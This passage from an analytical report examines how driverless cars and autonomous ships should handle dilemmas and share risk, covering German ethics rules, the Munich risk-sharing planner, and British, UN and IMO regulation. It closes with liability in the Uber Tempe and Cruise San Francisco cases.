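A rule of **protecting the passenger** would make the car brake here, since braking doesn't endanger the passenger. If the obstacle ahead were large enough to do so, the same rule would send the car onto the pavement, however many people were there. A Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's cars would always put their owners first, but had to retract the statement after an outcry. Nyholm suggests that the critics may not have pictured themselves as the owners.

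**The Rawlsian rule** comes from Derek Leben, who adapted the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing which position you will occupy. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. The highest risk of death for any one person is 30 per cent if the car brakes, 60 per cent if it swerves onto the pavement and 70 per cent if it steers into the wall, so it brakes.

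The rule ignores how many people share the highest risk. If ten people were in the road, the car would still brake, and the expected deaths would be three. Someone equally likely to be any of the 12 people involved would have a 25 per cent chance of dying if the car braked, and about a 5 per cent chance if it steered onto the pavement. People who don't know which position they will be in therefore seem to have reason to prefer minimising deaths, unless they care only about the worst position. Keeling has also argued against Leben's rule.

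**An owner's setting** could be the "ethical knob" proposed by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, which would let the user choose a point between altruism and egoism. Suppose the car minimises expected deaths but multiplies the passenger's risk of death by a weight the user chooses. The car steers into the wall if the weight is below about 0.88, steers onto the pavement if it is between 0.88 and 15, and brakes if it is above 15, so the bystander's life depends on a stranger's choice.

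Contissa and colleagues suggest charging selfish users a higher insurance premium. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller would instead require the same setting for everyone, because they think this would serve everyone's interests best. Patrick Lin calls personal settings a "terrible idea", because some people might choose on racist grounds. Nyholm sees a possible compromise in which the law sets limits and owners may be more altruistic within them.

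**Choosing at random** is impartial, but it gives three people the same chance as one. Expected deaths average 0.74 across the three actions, more than from steering into the wall. Paulo and colleagues describe a case in which a car will kill both a mother and her child unless it swerves towards one of them. If the car chose purely at random, it would sometimes kill both. The researchers suggest first ruling out actions that cause needless deaths and then choosing at random among the rest.

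**Having no special rule for dilemmas** is the simplest policy to explain, and it matches the option that participants in Paulo and colleagues' study liked best. But a car without such a rule won't necessarily brake in a straight line, because its ordinary cost function may still steer it onto the pavement. A company that wants its cars to brake in a straight line in these cases has to program them to do so.

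### Germany's rules

Germany has gone furthest in writing official rules for dilemma cases. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 guidelines in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property, and Rules 8 and 9 deal with choices between people.

Rule 8 says that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, including behaviour nobody could predict, so engineers can't standardise it or program an answer that is beyond ethical dispute. The commission compares the car with a human driver who kills one person to save several others. The driver acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not to blame. The court judges one set of circumstances after the event, and the commission doubts that anyone can turn such a judgement into a general instruction in advance.

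Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, and any offsetting of victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These statements seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a policy that lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger from a decision to sacrifice a particular person. Awad and colleagues read the rule as leaving it unclear whether a few people should be sacrificed to save many.

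Rule 9 also says that those who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". In the invented case, this appears to rule out steering onto the pavement, even though that has the fewest expected deaths. That would leave braking or hitting the wall, and the rule doesn't say that a passenger has to die for people who stepped into the road.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, also says existing guidelines and law prohibit this. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the Act's clause doesn't by itself forbid considering how many people are at risk.

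The ban is hard to apply because a planner could discriminate by age without an explicit rule to do so. An elderly person is more likely to die from the same impact than a healthy 30-year-old, so a planner that estimates injuries from body size or apparent age could steer towards the sturdier person. To comply fully, the developer would also have to keep such features out of the injury estimate, even if that made it less accurate.

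### Dilemma cases at sea

These surveys and proposals all concern cars, so their relevance to ships depends on how ships move and who is aboard. In open water, an early turn will usually avoid the choice. A dilemma is more likely in a narrow channel, where a large ship might have to choose between running down a kayak, hitting a gas carrier and running aground.

If the ship has no crew, running aground may put nobody in danger. There is then no conflict like the one between a car's passengers and pedestrians, and a rule that puts life ahead of property requires the ship to run aground rather than endanger people. The choice would be less clear for a tanker, whose spilled cargo could harm people on shore.

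Ships' crews have already faced a different kind of dilemma. In some of the fires that Wróbel and colleagues studied, releasing carbon dioxide to put out the fire might have killed a missing sailor. If an automatic system controlled the gas on a ship with people aboard, its designers would have to decide how long it should wait for a missing person while the fire spread towards everyone else.

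## How should a vehicle share risk among the people around it?

A driverless car shares out risk whenever it chooses a speed or a position in its lane. Suppose it is driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. If it moves away from the lorry, its passenger is safer but the cyclist is in more danger. The ethics of risk concerns how to share these probabilities of harm among people, rather than which person to hit in a dilemma. Researchers have written planning software designed to share risk fairly, but their published results come from simulated cars.

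The temptation to favour the passenger also arises in ordinary driving. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, a 2014 Google patent described how a car might position itself in its lane to minimise its own risk. They compare this with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, which the European Union banned because they made collisions worse for pedestrians and cyclists. Lane positioning is harder to inspect than a bull bar, because a tendency to drive 30 centimetres closer to cyclists would show up only in the software or in many recorded trips.

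Sharing risk is also easier to defend than choosing a victim, because nobody yet knows who will be hurt. Germany's ethics commission accepted general programming to reduce injuries on the condition that the victims were not yet known.

### Probability times harm

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, or R = p × H. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich that estimates both for every road user it detects.

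A neural network predicts where each road user will go, again with a bell-shaped spread, and the planner uses this to calculate the probability that the road user will be in the space the car will occupy. The calculation covers uncertainty about where people will go, but not errors in the car's sensors or steering.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the probability of a serious injury. The researchers fitted it to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

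Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres a second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is travelling at 5 metres a second and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 8.5 metres a second and the car's by about 0.5. If the same car hit a 15-tonne lorry, the car would undergo 91 per cent of the two vehicles' combined change in speed.

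The chance of a collision varies along a path, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H along it. It doesn't add the values from each moment, because a car that is close to a cyclist at one moment will probably still be close a tenth of a second later.

### The Munich planner

The Munich planner first sorts the possible paths by whether they meet its requirements, including a maximum acceptable risk that it may exceed only if no other option is available. It then compares scores within the best available group and, like other planners, takes the path with the best score. The score normally combines risk, comfort and travel time, but if no path meets the requirements, only risk counts.

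TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) gives the example of a car waiting to overtake a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car stays behind the cyclist until the risk to everyone is acceptable. The maximum acceptable risk can't be zero, because then the car would never set off.

The risk part of the cost combines four principles, where n is the number of road users:

- **Overall risk:** J_B = ΣR_i / n. This is the average risk.
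- **Equal treatment:** J_E = Σ|R_i − R_j| / (1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)). This is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** J_M = (max H_i)^γ, with γ at least 1. This is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power that reduces its influence.
- **Responsibility:** J_R = Σr_i R_i, with r_i from 0 up to but not including 1. This discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

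The total is J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R, where each w is a weight. The printed formula repeats J_B in the last term, but the accompanying text shows it should be J_R. The printed definition of J_R also lacks the division by n that the average has. Without that division, in a scene with ten road users, the overall-risk and responsibility terms together would reward the car for endangering anyone whose r is above 0.1. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never seek to do that, so they presumably meant to divide by n.

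Geisslinger and colleagues combine the principles because each can give terrible results alone. Their 2021 paper shows that a vehicle following only equal treatment would choose two certain deaths over a path on which one person is unharmed and the other has a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 0.01. A vehicle following only the worst-off rule would inflict a certain harm of 0.99 on any number of people rather than accept a 1 per cent chance that one person suffers a harm of 1.

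### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car can take either of two paths between the lorry and the cyclist. The risks are invented and given in units of 1 in 100,000.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 5 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 9 | 6 |
| Total | **10** | 11 |
| Highest risk to one person | 9 | **6** |
| Difference between the two | 8 | **1** |

A car that minimises the total risk takes path A. A car that protects the person at greatest risk, or makes the risks as equal as possible, takes path B. Over a million such journeys, path A would lead to about 100 serious injuries, 90 of them to cyclists, and path B to about 110, 60 of them to cyclists. The choice depends on whether sparing 30 cyclists is worth injuring 40 more passengers, who at least benefit from the journey.

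The Munich planner's worst-off term might not choose B, because it uses harm alone and ignores probability. The same risks could break down like this:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 10 in 100,000 chance of a harm of 0.1 | 25 in 100,000 chance of a harm of 0.2 |
| Cyclist | 30 in 100,000 chance of a harm of 0.3 | 15 in 100,000 chance of a harm of 0.4 |

Path B halves the cyclist's chance of being hit. But the greatest possible harm is higher on path B (0.4) than on path A (0.3), perhaps because the car passes faster on B. The worst-off term therefore favours A.

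Harm values are also far larger than risk values, so equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. In this example, a harm of 0.3 is more than 3,000 times the cyclist's risk of 9 in 100,000. The exponent γ is meant to reduce harm's influence. If the first three principles have equal weights and nobody is responsible for the danger, the planner chooses path A when γ is 10 and path B when γ is 11. A technical setting that few people would think to debate can therefore determine who bears more risk.

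### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic. Some scenarios came from real traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The ethical planner used equal weights, the selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard planner didn't consider risk.

Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. They showed the results for each group in charts but gave no numbers in the text. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone. The car's own risk was similar under both, but the ethical planner put much less risk on other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision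 hurts them more.

In the simulated collisions, however, total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of collisions and partly to unavoidable errors in the risk model. The ethical planner's clearest advantage is therefore in the risks its own model estimated, which is weaker evidence than fewer injuries would be.

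The other road users also followed fixed paths and didn't respond to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. In February 2023, TUM said it would test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

### Risk from the other driver's position

The Munich planner considers everyone's risk, but it estimates that risk from the information available to the car. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has the driverless car's exact intended path. But the other driver doesn't know the car is there and could move into its path.

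Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore wrote a planner that also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. They compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios. The egoistic version minimised the risk estimated from the car's position, the altruistic version minimised the risk estimated from other road users' positions, and the collective version minimised the average of the two.

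Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The researchers also measured the combined risk, which was equal or lower with the collective version. The percentages alone don't show this because they have different baselines. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put a lot of risk on the car without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

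Considering other people sometimes made the car faster. In the merging scenarios, the collective version covered 94.2 metres on average when others could easily predict its movements, compared with 92.6 for the egoistic version. When others were very uncertain about its movements, the collective version held back and covered 91.6 metres.

However, the researchers set those levels of uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. A real car would have to work out whether a particular driver had noticed it. Also, 547 of the 683 scenarios were variations on a single T-junction, so the results may not hold for a cyclist on a narrow street.

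### Learning to share risk

The risk that Li and Okhrin trained their planner to keep below a limit came from the Munich formulas for overall risk, equal treatment and the worst-off. They trained the planner by reinforcement learning in 1,300 scenarios recorded in real traffic and tested it in 75 others. These are the average risk scores with the strictest limit:

| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
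|---|---|---|
| No risk cost in training | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut the risk to others by three-quarters, since a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. The ethical planner reduced the risk to others further at all three cost limits the researchers tried. At two of them, the car itself was also at lower risk than with the selfish planner, which suggests that protecting others need not put the passenger at much more risk. But the scores varied widely between scenarios, so the differences between the two planners are uncertain.

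In one scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The planner that did not factor in risk tried to overtake through a small gap. The ethical planner stayed behind, although its formulas gave cyclists no special priority.

Training mattered as much as the ethical formulas. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin trained the planner on them more often. Without this change, the ethical version put slightly more risk on others (0.165) than the selfish version (0.154).

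The scores are useful for comparing planners but aren't real injury rates. If the expected position of another road user is the same as the car's, the method gives a collision probability of 1, however uncertain that position is. The researchers also tested the planners with the same kind of score they had used in training.

### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to reach a social consensus on the weights and the maximum risk, informed by studies of what people prefer. They don't recommend values themselves, and they accept that these could differ between countries and perhaps between individuals.

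*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and these principles can directly oppose each other. The two paths past the cyclist are a simple example of such a conflict. The 2021 paper's answer is that no single principle is adequate, and that explicit weights let an investigator see which principle dominated a decision. That is a real advantage over a planner whose priorities nobody has written down. But the main ethical question remains open until somebody sets the weights and gives reasons for them.

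*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, also from Munich, proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. This could help set the maximum, but the comparison is imperfect. A patient bears the risk of a medicine and also gets the benefit, while a cyclist bears some of the risk of a taxi ride that benefits someone else. Setting a maximum for each person's risk, and not just for the total, would give the cyclist some protection. If that maximum were 8 in 100,000, the car couldn't take path A while path B was available.

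Public authorities set speed limits, which already make a similar trade between risk and convenience for everyone. That is a good precedent for not letting manufacturers or passengers set the weights.

### Should consent or a helmet count?

A passenger might agree to take more risk. Geisslinger and colleagues repeat an example from Gogoll and Müller in which an old couple are willing to be sacrificed because they feel they have lived a fulfilled life, while a father wants his car never to sacrifice him. The couple and the father can each decide only for themselves. It would be reasonable to let the couple choose path B, but the father's refusal doesn't give him a right to put the extra risk on a cyclist. Cyclists haven't agreed to a particular level of risk just by using the road, especially if they have no other way to get to work.

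TUM says the team classified road users partly by their willingness to take risks. The published formulas contain no term for willingness, so it isn't clear how it would affect the vehicle's path.

If a vehicle accounts for protective equipment, a motorcyclist who wears a helmet becomes the safer person to hit. The Munich planner mostly avoids this problem because its harm estimate doesn't consider helmets, and the car can't tell whether people in other vehicles are wearing seat belts. This makes the estimates less accurate, but the planner doesn't assign anyone more risk for wearing a helmet. It does distinguish people inside vehicles from people outside them, which is easier to defend because the vehicle that protects its occupants also creates most of the danger to everyone else.

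The car also can't tell how many people are in another vehicle. The formulas count road users, so a full bus could affect the average only as much as a car with just a driver.

### Are the estimates accurate enough?

Very small probabilities are hard to estimate because they depend on the edges of a bell-shaped spread, where there is little data. Suppose a cyclist would have to move 1.28 metres sideways to hit the car. If the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 100,000. If the standard deviation is actually 40 centimetres, the chance is about 69 in 100,000, so a ten-centimetre error makes the estimate wrong by a factor of nearly 70.

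This kind of error is realistic. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as the Munich planner and found that it often made physically impossible predictions. It was also overconfident, particularly about the first moments of each prediction. They switched to a simpler method whenever a prediction implied an impossible acceleration.

Geisslinger and colleagues think driving software should include ethics even though no risk model will be perfect. This is reasonable, because a car without explicit risk estimates still exposes people to risk. A planner can also rank paths correctly if it overestimates or underestimates everyone's risk by the same factor.

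But the planner may misjudge the risk to cyclists more than the risk to its own passenger. If the true risk to the cyclist were more than a third higher than estimated on both paths, path B would also have the lower total risk. A maximum acceptable risk is even more sensitive to such errors, because it depends on the size of the estimates and not just their order. If the planner underestimates a risk by a factor of 70, it could approve an overtaking manoeuvre whose risk is far above the maximum.

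### Should people who create a risk bear more of it?

The Munich planner can assign responsibility to road users for breaking a traffic rule, for driving something heavy and fast, or for having had more options to avoid the collision, as a driver following another car usually has. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair and discourages abuse. If pedestrians know that a driverless car will always stop, some may deliberately step out in front of it.

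Responsibility can reverse the choice between the two paths, even for a car that minimises only overall risk. If r is 0.5 for the cyclist, perhaps because they ran a red light, the totals become 5.5 for path A and 8 for path B, so the car still takes path A, by a wider margin. If r is instead 0.5 for the passenger, because their journey brings a heavy car onto the road, the totals are 9.5 and 8.5 and the car takes path B. It does so for any passenger value above 0.25.

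The case for discounting the risk to people who break rules is much weaker than the case for making heavy vehicles bear more risk, because a car can measure mass and speed fairly well but can't tell why someone ran into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian may be careless or may be running for his life, but reply that a planner can use only the information it has. They keep the discount, r, below 1 so that the planner always gives some weight to everyone's safety.

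That reply doesn't help children enough. The nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica crossed outside the crosswalk, so a planner that discounts the risk to rule-breakers could have given her safety less weight. The Munich planner is also designed to ignore age, so it couldn't make an exception for her.

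## Who sets the standard of conduct, and who answers for a death?

Companies that build driverless cars make many choices that affect strangers, such as how fast a car passes a parked van. Lawmakers have left most of these choices open, but Britain and the United Nations require a car to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. When someone dies, courts and regulators must still decide who answers for it, and the two best-known American cases ended very differently for the people and companies involved.

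### The careful and competent driver

British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Driving below that standard is careless, and one test for dangerous driving is whether it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the idea to self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

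The government published a draft of those principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The document sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver and explains why the government rejected both a lower and a higher one.

The lower standard was that of the average driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful people do 90 per cent of all driving and have one injury crash per million miles, while careless or impaired people do the other 10 per cent and have 21. The average is then three per million miles. A driverless car with two would have a third fewer injury crashes than average, but twice as many as a careful driver.

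The department cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that driverless cars can drive more safely than the average driver, but accepts that it comes from one company outside Britain.

The higher standard would be something like the best system engineers can build. Some people who responded to the government thought a careful human was too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired. The department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would go beyond the UN rules and delay cars that could save lives. The lack of a definition is a weak objection, since the government could write one. The argument about delay is stronger, but it depends on the cars being safer than the people they replace.

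Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also considered a standard between these two, that of a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. In later workshops, people accepted this standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver.

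The draft sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The Department for Transport argues that early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and that crash figures become available only after a vehicle has been approved for the road. This argument is reasonable for the first approval, because a fleet must drive so many miles to show a lower death rate. It is less persuasive once a company's vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

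### Applying it to a situation nobody listed

The main attraction of this standard is that it doesn't need a list of situations. Neither Britain nor the UN has laid down a procedure for judging an unexpected one, but a court or regulator could proceed like this:

1. Use the car's records to establish what it detected, and what it could have detected.
2. Ask what a careful and competent driver in the same place would have expected to happen.
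3. Ask what that driver would have done, beginning several seconds before the emergency.
4. Compare that with what the car did, without using anything that became known only afterwards.

The flooded road in San Antonio would be an easy case. If the reports are right, the car detected that the water might be too deep but only slowed down. A careful driver would have stopped, and a regulator could conclude that without a specific rule about floods. The collision in Santa Monica is harder, because careful drivers might disagree about whether 17 mph was too fast outside a school at drop-off time. The standard is still the right one there, but two reasonable judges could reach different conclusions.

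The standard of conduct also has to cover machines that can detect more than people can. An infrared camera might pick up a pedestrian in the dark whom no human driver could have seen. If the car ignored her, a standard based on human eyesight would excuse it. British law on careless driving suggests a better answer, because it judges drivers partly on what they actually knew. By analogy, a car that has detected someone should have to act on that information.

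A fleet of driverless cars is harder to compare with one human driver, because a car waiting at a dead traffic light does little harm unless dozens do it at once.

Proposed guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They can use a model of a driver, such as Waymo's NIEON driver, or a description of good behaviour. The guidance does not rank one above the other.

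The choice of model driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose someone steps out 10 metres ahead of a car doing 30 kilometres an hour. The car responds in 0.75 seconds, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and hits the person at about 15 kilometres an hour. It passes if the model driver responds in one second, and so would hit the person at about 24 kilometres an hour, but fails if the model driver responds in half a second and would stop in time.

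Britain prefers to describe how the car should behave. Its draft has ten principles, including predicting hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, using as its benchmark a human driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Describing behaviour is a better way to judge whether a car was going too fast in the first place, a question that Waymo's comparison with its model driver leaves out.

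But a vehicle that behaves well in a test may not behave well everywhere. The department assumes that if a vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, the fleet will match careful and competent drivers. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a change to another part of the software, so a test before that change could have missed the problem.

The principles can also conflict. If a cyclist falls in front of a car and the next lane is empty, the first principle requires the car to obey the road markings, while the third requires it to act to avoid harm. The draft doesn't rank the principles. The Act leaves some room by defining "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

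### The rules for cars in December 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June. The rules require these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and show that its tests, including simulations, are credible. It must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, keep monitoring it on the road, and fit equipment that records safety data.

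The rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The weakness of all safety cases is that the company itself writes the argument that its vehicle is safe, so an outside authority has to be able to find the argument's faults.

The forum put the same requirements into two international agreements with different legal effects, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's approvals, so one lenient authority could let a car into many countries. The requirements under this agreement were not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of them on 30 July, and they will take effect six months after that date unless more than a fifth of the countries object by then.

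The United States, China and Canada are outside the 1958 agreement but voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Countries may write these rules into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes. The vote alone doesn't give an American or Chinese company new duties.

**Britain** has passed its Automated Vehicles Act, but the system it sets up is not yet running. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* expected the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027. Once the system is running, a company will need the government's authorisation, and ministers will have to report every year on how safely the vehicles drive. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety*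 says companies must also disclose safety data and face criminal penalties if they don't.

**The United States** has federal standards for the vehicle but none for how well an automated driving system drives. Koopman told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that regulators relied on recalls, often after significant harm. He wanted the government to make companies follow the industry's own safety standards. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked the public about the UN rules before the June vote, which could eventually lead to a federal standard.

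**California** controls driverless cars through permits, which it can restrict or suspend. When Waymo's cars drove into a freeway construction zone in November, the state could bar them from freeways without first proving what was wrong with the software. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also requires companies to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message.

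**China** led the drafting of the core of the UN rules and is writing its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The draft standard was complete and awaiting approval by late June, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a German-language report on China.org.cn. The draft standard includes standardised test scenarios, which make companies easier to compare but also give developers a list to prepare for.

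### A master ashore

Under the MASS Code, IMO says, an autonomous or remotely controlled ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. This comparison is looser than the one for cars because it includes the hull, the engines and the crew as well as the steering.

The Code is goal-based, which means it sets the result a ship must achieve and lets the designer choose the means. For example, it can require a ship to keep a proper lookout without specifying how many cameras to fit. According to Morgan (2026) in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, the Code takes this approach because technology is changing quickly, and detailed rules written now might be out of date before they became binding. The drawback is that two countries may accept very different evidence that a ship has met the same goal.

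IMO's code for autonomous ships, in effect since 1 July 2026 but still voluntary, covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and adds to SOLAS, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO has deferred the question of passenger ships. It plans to start developing a binding version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

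Before then, IMO wants countries to share what they learn from using the voluntary Code. The Coast Guard expects IMO's safety committee to settle the arrangements for this at its December 2026 session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) dates the session 14 to 18 December, so the committee had made no decision in the first days of the month. The amendments listed for adoption at that session don't include a binding MASS Code.

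Under the Code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. If someone died in a collision, the family would at least know who was in charge of the ship. But it may be unfair to blame a master in an office for a turn that software made in seconds. A fair inquiry would examine the decisions the master could control, such as whether to sail in fog with a faulty camera and whether to take over after an alarm.

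Schuler reports that IMO's earlier review left open the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators, and liability for decisions made by software. Friedman adds that the draft Code didn't make clear whether humans must run a remote operations centre. She also points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as something people cause, so a spill caused directly by an autonomous system might fall outside the definition. This gap seems avoidable, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and people still build the ship and send it to sea.

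### Who paid for Tempe and San Francisco

A death or serious injury can have three kinds of legal consequence. A criminal conviction punishes a person or company for wrongdoing and requires strong proof, usually including proof of a blameworthy state of mind. Civil liability makes someone pay for the harm. A regulator can also require repairs to the system to protect others, without showing that anyone behaved badly.

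| | Tempe, 2018 (Uber) | San Francisco, 2023 (Cruise) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | The employee at the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment; prosecutors did not charge Uber | Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 |
| Civil liability | Uber settled with the victim's family | Cruise settled with the injured woman |
| Repair | Uber stopped testing and changed its software | California suspended Cruise's permits; Cruise recalled 950 cars |

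In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the employee with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed the system to delay braking and had left her to watch the road alone. Prosecutors charged her but not the people who made those decisions.

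Researchers call this a moral crumple zone, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the wider system, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Koopman asks lawmakers to prevent it. The same could happen to a ship's master, or to the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

Cruise was penalized for what it told officials, not for how its car drove. Its crash report to NHTSA omitted that the car had dragged the woman. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024, and California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, fined it $112,500 for withholding information. Federal prosecutors then filed a criminal charge over the false report but agreed to drop it if Cruise paid $500,000 and met other conditions for three years.

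Those penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had spent billions. Losing its permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Regulators can punish concealment without resolving a hard technical dispute about the software, and they need honest reports to find the next fault. But because Cruise settled with the woman, no court decided whether the car's driving fell below the proper standard.

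### Could nobody be to blame?

Some philosophers think learned systems create a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias gave the argument its best-known form in 2004. Applied to a driverless car, it runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control.
2. A learned driving model gets its behaviour from examples, so its engineers can't predict everything it will do.
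3. The passenger isn't driving, and blaming or punishing the software would be pointless.
4. So when the model kills someone, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The second step is weak because engineers may be unable to foresee a particular mistake and still know that their model makes mistakes of that kind. Similarly, someone who knows their dog bites can be held responsible without knowing whom it will bite next. A court can judge a company's decision to release a model without checking how it behaves around children, as it would any other human decision.

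Neither the Tempe case nor the San Francisco case shows such a gap. Investigators traced the failures to choices people had made, such as designing software that didn't account for pedestrians who cross mid-block. Failures could be harder to trace with an end-to-end model, but people still choose its training data, tests and release date.

A company might test its car thoroughly and fix every fault it finds, and the car might still kill someone in a way nobody could reasonably have expected. This can also happen in ordinary driving, such as when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel. Nobody is guilty in either case, but the victim's family still needs money, and other people still need protection if the danger could recur.

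Koopman would give an automated driving system the same duty of care as a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach. If a driverless car ran a red light and hit someone, the injured person could base their claim on the car running the light, as they would against a human driver. Under product liability, they would usually have to show that the product was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the software. Koopman would keep product liability as a last resort. His approach fits most accidents well, but it helps less when nobody can say what a careful driver would have done.

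**The operator should be held responsible.** Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licensed operator for vehicles that drive a whole journey without anyone in charge. The UK government says this operator's duties include keeping the vehicles roadworthy and responding to incidents. A separate company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the car will not be responsible for its driving while it drives itself, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*. Dividing the duties this way makes sense if the law also specifies who is responsible when they overlap. For example, a remote assistant may give a wrong answer because the operator trained them poorly or because the software's question was flawed.

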